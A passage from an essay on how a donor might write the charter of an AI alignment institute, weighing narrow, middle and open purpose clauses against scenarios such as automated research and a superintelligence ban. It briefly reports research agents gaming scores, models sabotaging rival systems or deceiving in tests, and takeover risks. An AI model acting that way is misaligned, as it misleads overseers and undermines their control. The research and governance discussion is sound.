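In the model, the trustees' bias doesn't depend on how much power they have, but in reality wide discretion can make a board more biased, because outsiders gain more by influencing it. If full freedom raised b from 0.2 to 0.3, the loss from delegation would rise from 0.04 to 0.09, slightly more than the loss from the fixed budget. The risk of capture is greatest when the outsiders also provide the money, as Congress does for the Smithsonian and investors do for OpenAI. Buffett's unanimity rule was partly a defence against a milder form of this pressure.

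The model also assumes that the institution already has its money. But some donors will give less to a charity if its trustees might change its purpose. A charity with a fixed purpose that raised 50 per cent more money could do more good overall, even if it made somewhat worse decisions. This could decide the question for an institution that depends on annual fundraising, as MIRI does, though it hardly matters for a fully endowed one.

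The hardest problem is that b measures distance from what the founder wanted, and people disagree about what that was. Lenkowsky would presumably say that the Carnegie Corporation's trustees had a large bias in the 1970s, and the foundation would say they had almost none. OpenAI had several founders, so a director who was unbiased by Altman's standard could be badly biased by Musk's. The model can't settle these disputes because it assumes the founder's wishes are known.

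### Studies of restricted gifts

Statistical studies of donors' restrictions cover hundreds of ordinary charities, so they avoid some of the problems with famous cases. Most are about restrictions on how a charity may spend a gift, and they provide little evidence about changes to a charity's whole purpose.

*How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh, 2025) studied 567 American nonprofits that received unrestricted gifts from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott between 2020 and 2022. The gifts averaged $8.4 million, or 97 per cent of the average recipient's 2019 revenue, and most recipients had little warning. Walsh matched each recipient with four nonprofits of similar size and finances, and compared how the two groups changed afterwards.

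Within two years, the recipients had raised their spending by slightly more than the value of the gift and attracted additional donations and government grants worth 64 per cent of it. They spent about a quarter of the gift's value on grants to other organisations and individuals. Although they were free to do something new, they divided the rest in roughly the same way as their earlier spending.

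Walsh tested a common argument against restrictions, the nonprofit starvation cycle, which holds that donors who pay only for specific projects leave charities too little for offices, computers and savings. If that were true, charities with unrestricted money should put a larger share of it toward those things. Overhead's share of spending rose by only about three-quarters of a percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change, and savings did not rise relative to spending. Charities that had previously depended more on restricted money did not respond differently.

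After two years, pay had risen. The highest-paid employee earned 9 per cent more than in the matched charities, the next four 13.6 per cent more, and the other staff 5.8 per cent more. Walsh reads the larger increases near the top as a sign that restrictions had been limiting self-interest, but acknowledges that better pay may also have kept good managers or made them more productive. If self-interest is the explanation, limiting executive pay would address it directly, whereas restricting the charity's projects would also rule out useful choices.

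The study compares the effect of receiving a large unrestricted gift with that of receiving no such gift, so it doesn't show what the same charities would have done with a restricted $8.4 million. Scott also chose organisations with stable finances and experienced leaders, which are probably the least likely to misuse freedom. And two years is too short to reveal changes of direction like those that took Carnegie's trustees decades.

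Evidence that restrictions do harm comes from *Service Delivery Under Pressure* (Hung and Berrett, 2021), a study of American arts nonprofits from 2011 to 2018. According to The NonProfit Times, the study found that organisations with more restricted money produced less, and that this relationship was most negative when most of the donations carried permanent restrictions and weaker when a larger share of the restrictions were temporary.

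Hung and Berrett suggest that permanent restrictions leave managers short of money for administration, publicity and fundraising. This is hard to reconcile with Walsh's finding on overhead, though the two studies cover different kinds of charity. Timing may also explain part of the relationship. Permanently restricted gifts include land, artworks and endowments, and a charity can usually spend only the income from an endowment. A museum that puts $10 million into an endowment and spends 5 per cent a year has $500,000 for exhibitions this year. If it could spend the whole gift at once, it would put on far more exhibitions at first but might have nothing left from the gift in ten years.

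## Three draft charters for an alignment institute

Suppose a founder wants to give $50 million of shares in an AI company to a new alignment institute with nine trustees. Three drafts of the purpose clause cover most of the range between Franklin's precise instructions and the freedom Carnegie gave his Corporation. The narrow draft names a research method:

> The Institute shall conduct and publish research in mechanistic interpretability to make advanced AI systems safer. Mechanistic interpretability means explaining what a trained neural network does by examining its internal workings.

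The middle draft fixes the end, frees the means and sets a vote for changing everything else:

> The Institute's purpose is to reduce the risk that AI systems cause serious harm by acting in ways that the people responsible for them did not intend or cannot correct. The trustees may use any lawful and charitable means that they honestly believe will serve this purpose. Two-thirds of all the trustees may amend any term of this charter except the purpose, and their amendments also apply to money already given.

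The open draft gives the trustees full authority:

> The Institute shall begin by advancing the alignment of AI systems. The trustees have full authority to decide what alignment means, how to pursue it, and when to replace it with another charitable purpose. This authority covers all the Institute's money, whenever received.

The middle and open drafts mention money already given so that the trustees' powers also cover past gifts. Both drafts stay within the legal category of charity, unlike the gift to the Bishop of Durham. The open draft sets no special voting threshold, so five of the nine trustees could change the purpose.

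### What the words cover

A charter should define any word that people might later fight over. These definitions would do for a first version:

| Words | Draft | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "internal workings" | Narrow | A network's neurons, connections and the numbers it computes while running, as opposed to its inputs and outputs |
| "people responsible" | Middle | The developer that trains a system and the organisation or person that deploys it, but not every user |
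| "did not intend" | Middle | Would object to if they understood it, even if the system followed their literal instructions |
| "cannot correct" | Middle | Cannot stop or retrain in time to prevent the harm |
| "serious harm" | Middle | Many deaths, damage on the scale of a major disaster, or a lasting loss of human control |
| "all the trustees" | Middle | All nine seats, so an absence or a vacancy counts against a change |
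| "full authority" | Open | The trustees need not show that the old purpose has failed |

The middle draft avoids the word "alignment" because experts mean different things by it. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought that choosing between the considered values of one Claude model and those of a median human would be a close call. In August 2026 the new executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that "Modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent". Hubinger was judging the models' values, while ARC's director was thinking of models that take unintended actions to succeed at a task. Both worry about future systems, but if a charter's purpose were "to align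 AI systems", they might disagree widely about how much work the institute had left to do on today's models.

ARC's director also uses a third standard. When a reader asked how existing methods could work for superintelligence if they already fail, the director replied that a method "breaks down" only when people can't get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. A system that cheats on its tasks but never seizes power would meet that standard, even though it doesn't do what its users intended.

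AI companies use "alignment" more broadly still. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company's alignment team studies the risks of AI models and also develops the "ideal persona" for its assistant. That persona is based on Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the company's own intentions for Claude's values. Under the open draft, trustees could fund work to make a commercial assistant more pleasant and call it alignment. The middle draft would require them to argue that the work reduced the risk of serious harm, which is true of only some work on a model's character.

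### Seven events

| Event | Narrow draft | Middle draft | Open draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most alignment research | Can automate its own method; can check other work only by that method | Can move to checking AI's work | Same, or can leave the field |
| A favoured approach generalizes poorly | Unharmed if the approach is someone else's; stuck if it is interpretability | Can switch approach | Can switch approach or cause |
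| AI settles a central mathematical question | Must carry on whatever the answer | Can close or expand a programme | Same, or can change the purpose |
| A law pauses frontier development | Can study models it may still use | Can also help write or defend the rules | Can do so, or decide the problem is over |
| A government redefines the field | No effect | Little effect | Can follow the new definition |
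| Trustees want to build frontier AI | Hard to justify | Allowed | Allowed |
| The endowment grows twentyfold | May run short of good projects | Room for most large projects | Can fund other causes |

The middle and open drafts give nearly the same results in the first three rows. The open draft's extra freedom matters mainly when the trustees want to stop working on alignment altogether.

### When AI does the research

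AI agents can already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to two days. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and shared their scores.

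The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

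An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, a difference large enough to change what an institute should do. If the new institute spends 5 per cent of its $50 million each year, its $2.5 million budget would buy about 17,000 hours of human work or 625,000 hours of agents' work, before paying for the computers that train the models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which agents closed 97 per cent of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers, for about $18,000.

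The agents could test their methods against benchmarks, which much alignment research lacks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Irving and colleagues argue that automated research could look compelling but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. Agents may also cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score.

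An institute could therefore leave the measurable problems to agents and have its staff design tests, repeat experiments and look for mistakes. The narrow draft permits only part of this. The institute's staff could examine an agent's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, but they could hardly spend a year checking other people's training methods or proofs.

### When a method fails or a theorem falls

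In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly": a model trained to behave well in some situations may behave badly in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues had studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in their tests, such as a chance to sabotage a competing system. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

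When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own dilemmas, worked as well on these tests and better on a broader audit. Founders who name a method should therefore name a broad one. A charter for "training AI systems by demonstration" would have committed its trustees to the weaker approach, while one for "training AI systems to behave well" would have let them switch.

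The same is true of interpretability. Lindsey reports that the team used to aim at fully understanding neural networks and now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers need to look inside them. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to "directly solve problems". The narrow draft would let its trustees follow Lindsey's team, because that team still examines the internal workings of models. The trustees could not do so if the founder had defined the method as the complete reverse-engineering of a network.

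A mathematical result could upset a research programme faster. In 2023, ARC's researchers formulated a conjecture based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics should have an explanation. *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes the researchers' belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for their belief in ARC's whole agenda, which is to find explanations of what neural networks do and use them to predict misbehaviour.

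An AI system could plausibly settle such a question between two board meetings. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, two months after an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In August Willison (2026) described OpenAI's solutions, at less than $2,000 each, to ten problems with no progress on their main result for at least a decade. He noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

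If AI proved ARC's conjecture, the trustees would still have to decide whether to continue. ARC's director thinks the agenda rests on two bets. The proof would support the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, and the director gives that less than a 50% chance.

A disproof would be harder to interpret, because the counterexample might be a contrived network unlike any that companies train. Trustees under the narrow draft would have a strong incentive to dismiss the disproof, since they would have nothing else to spend the money on. Trustees under the middle draft could ask an outsider whether the result mattered and move the money if it did.

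ARC's director gives the agenda about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Success would be so valuable that those odds can justify a research programme, but they are poor odds for a permanent purpose clause.

### When a government steps in

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, but an institute that may last for decades should be ready for some version of it to become law.

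All three institutes would have to obey such a law, and this bill's wording could cause them trouble. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A broad reading might cover models that companies already sell. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans. Alignment researchers sometimes train small models to deceive in order to test ways of detecting deception, and the sponsors' summary doesn't mention an exemption for research.

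The narrow institute would suffer most, because it can do little without models to examine. Trustees with the middle draft could help the new department decide what counts as safe, which would matter a lot if companies needed the department's approval to deploy a system. They could also argue publicly for keeping the pause, much as MIRI would. A founder who wants to pay for research but not campaigns would have to say so in the charter, because the middle draft allows both. Trustees with the open draft might conclude that the government had taken over the problem and move on to another cause. That could be premature, since this pause would end once the rules were written and the law wouldn't bind other countries.

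Britain's AI Safety Institute is a milder example. When the government launched it in November 2023, the stated goal was to "explore all the risks", eWeek reports. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse.

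People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek called the new remit a significant departure, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described a turn towards defence and national security. Ten days after the renaming, a minister said in a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025) that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Alignment research continued there after the renaming, and some of the researchers later left to start Resolution.

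A private institute wouldn't have to follow a minister's definition, but grants and public attention might lead it to do so anyway. The middle draft protects against this fairly well. It covers a criminal who tricks a company's system into helping with a cyberattack, because the company didn't intend that, but not a criminal who downloads a model and runs it himself, because he is then responsible for the system and it does what he intends. A founder who cares equally about both dangers should widen the purpose now, because the trustees can't do it later. The open draft lets trustees follow the government in either direction, whether they are persuaded by its reasons or want its grants.

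### When trustees want to build, or the money multiplies

The middle draft lets trustees use any lawful and charitable means they honestly believe in, so they could copy OpenAI's argument for building frontier AI almost word for word. This is its most serious weakness. The open draft shares it, but a founder who chose that draft has at least accepted that the trustees may do anything charitable. Under the narrow draft, the trustees could train a model in order to examine it, but would struggle to explain why examining it required a commercial product.

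If the founder's shares rose twentyfold, as Beryl Buck's did, the institute would have $1 billion and could spend $50 million a year. Interpretability research could probably use that much, because computing is expensive, but the later projects might be much worse than the first. The middle draft would let the trustees spread the money across theory, experiments, testing and policy. Only the open draft would let them decide that alignment has enough money and that another charitable purpose needs it more.

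### How long the first trustees can block a change

In the middle draft, two-thirds of nine is six, so any four trustees can block an amendment. Suppose each trustee serves a single eight-year term and the terms end at even intervals. The board then gains 9 ÷ 8 = 1.125 new members a year, and six of the nine will be new after:

6 ÷ 1.125 ≈ 5.3 years

Until then, at least four trustees chosen by the founder remain on the board, and they can block any amendment if they vote together. After that, trustees the founder never chose can rewrite everything except the purpose without any votes from the original board. Under the open draft, they can do this after about 4.4 years with only five votes, and they can replace the purpose too.

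The founder can lengthen this period, for example by setting twelve-year terms, so that the six new trustees would be in place after eight years. The charter could instead require two votes two years apart, so that six new trustees could not complete an amendment by themselves until about 7.3 years after the founding. Delay is a disadvantage in a field where a result can change the work within months, so it makes most sense for rules the founder especially wants to protect and least for ordinary matters such as how often the board meets.

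### Five additions to the middle draft

The founder could forbid certain means and allow all others. A ban on following OpenAI's route might read: "The Institute shall not train an AI system more capable than every system already available to the public, or control or fund an organisation that does." This relative standard is better than a fixed limit on computing power, which would soon be out of date.

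Even so, the ban could block useful work. Chen and colleagues used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, to behave better. In about 60 hours, the early version reached 65 per cent on their alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. A company might invite the institute to do the same with an unreleased model, and the institute would have to refuse under the ban. The founder should therefore exempt work that improves the behaviour of another developer's model without making it more capable.

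The ban also needs its own protection, because under the middle draft six trustees could delete it and start building a week later. The founder could require eight votes instead. If each trustee independently had a 70 per cent chance of favouring the deletion, it would pass about 73 per cent of the time with six votes required and 20 per cent with eight. The drawback is that the ban would be nearly as hard to remove if it turned out to be a mistake, for example if every company refused to let outsiders study its models.

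Another addition would require the trustees to publish their reasons within 30 days of any amendment or major change of programme. Donors would then know what they are now funding, and a dated record of the decision would help a donor in Musk's position. Lindsey's account of why the interpretability team changed direction is a good model, because it lists the developments that led to the change. Trustees may write something bland, and they may be slower to drop a failing project if they have to explain the failure in public. They will also sometimes have a good reason to withhold details, such as a model weakness that criminals could exploit.

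A scheduled review would deal with boards that never decide anything. The charter could require the trustees to say, every two years, whether they would start each programme today if it didn't already exist. Such a review might have ended the Carnegie Institution's work on eugenics sooner, if someone on the board had been willing to answer honestly. Reviews take up staff time, and they can make researchers choose projects that will look good within two years. The founder can limit this harm by letting the trustees exempt a long project from one review if they state a date by which they expect to know whether it has worked.

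A spending deadline limits how long later trustees can drift and gives the institute more to spend now. If the $50 million earns 5 per cent a year, the trustees can spend $2.5 million a year forever, or about $4 million a year for 20 years and then close. *Returning to ARC* gives a reason to hurry. The director expects that if existing alignment methods break down, the world will probably gain only months or years to find new ones, not decades, so researchers would need to have done much of the thinking beforehand.

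The falling cost of research is an argument against a deadline, since an institute that waits may get far more for each dollar. A deadline also makes it harder to recruit people near the end, and it leaves no money for a problem that appears in year 21. The founder could let the trustees extend the deadline once, by five years, if eight of them vote for it.

The last addition is a founder's letter with worked examples. It should say that the trustees may disregard it. Three examples might be enough:

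> If AI systems come to do most of the research, I hope you will pay people to check it. Work on an AI company's assistant is within the purpose if it makes the assistant less likely to cause a disaster, but not if it only makes the assistant more popular. If another institute is already doing your best project well, consider giving it your money.

Examples like these help trustees read the purpose as the founder did, especially once nobody on the board remembers the founder. They take very little effort to write. But cautious trustees may treat them as a complete list, or apply an example from 2026 to technology that no longer resembles it. Explaining the reason for each example would help, because trustees can apply a reason to a case the founder never imagined.

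### The best case for the narrow draft

A donor to the narrow institute knows what the money will buy, which matters most if the institute has to keep raising money. Because the institute can't change its method, it will never have to wonder, as MIRI did, whether its supporters will pay for the new work.

The narrow draft also protects research that has gone out of fashion. Two of the leading interpretability teams turned away from trying to understand networks completely. But in October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the prospects for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than he had feared. Many researchers had concluded that networks mix unrelated ideas in the same neurons. Cammarata found that in one well-known image model, most of this mixing came from ordinary design flaws. Once those were fixed,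 at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the final layer were easy to interpret.

If Cammarata is right, an institute that had to keep studying neurons would have been well placed, and trustees free to follow the field might have stopped studying them just before the good news. Researchers often can't say in advance how an explanation will prove useful, so a board that keeps asking for quick benefits may abandon the best work.

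Outsiders would also find it harder to capture the narrow institute. An AI company might offer $20 million to improve its assistant's personality, or a government might offer the same for work on fraud. Trustees with the narrow draft can refuse by pointing to the purpose clause, without having to trust their own judgment about a tempting offer, much as each of Buffett's children can cite a sibling's veto.

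The draft is a gamble on one method, but the field can spread its risk across several. ARC's director argues that if several groups with similar resources each pursued an equally promising gamble, some would succeed. By that reasoning, a founder can justify tying one institute to interpretability when others are working on theory, training and policy. The argument is weaker if most founders choose the same fashionable method, and it favours a narrow charter with an end date over a permanent one.

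### The best case for the open draft

The middle draft protects a purpose that may be a mistake, as MIRI's first aim was. In ten years, a founder might discover that the greatest danger all along was AI that obeys a few of the people responsible for it too well, rather than AI that disobeys them. Research that makes systems more obedient could then do harm, and the trustees could not change the purpose even if all nine saw this.

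Alignment may also turn out to be easier than the founder expects. ARC's director guesses that existing methods have a 20 to 30 per cent chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, but adds that even if they hold up, developers could apply them too carelessly to prevent a takeover. If the methods work and developers use them well, a $1 billion institute with the middle draft might have to keep looking for alignment problems until its money ran out, and stretch its purpose to fit whatever it found, much as Carnegie's peace trustees did.

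Trustees with full authority over the purpose don't need to stretch the charter's wording. They can announce that they have stopped working on alignment, explain why, and accept the criticism. Donors and staff may dislike the decision, but they will know it has been made. The trustees also won't spend years in court, as the San Francisco Foundation did, to find out whether they may act on what they have learned.

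All of this depends on who the trustees are. The open draft suits a founder who has nine particular people in mind and expects them to do the most important work themselves. But five of those nine will have left within four and a half years under the eight-year terms.
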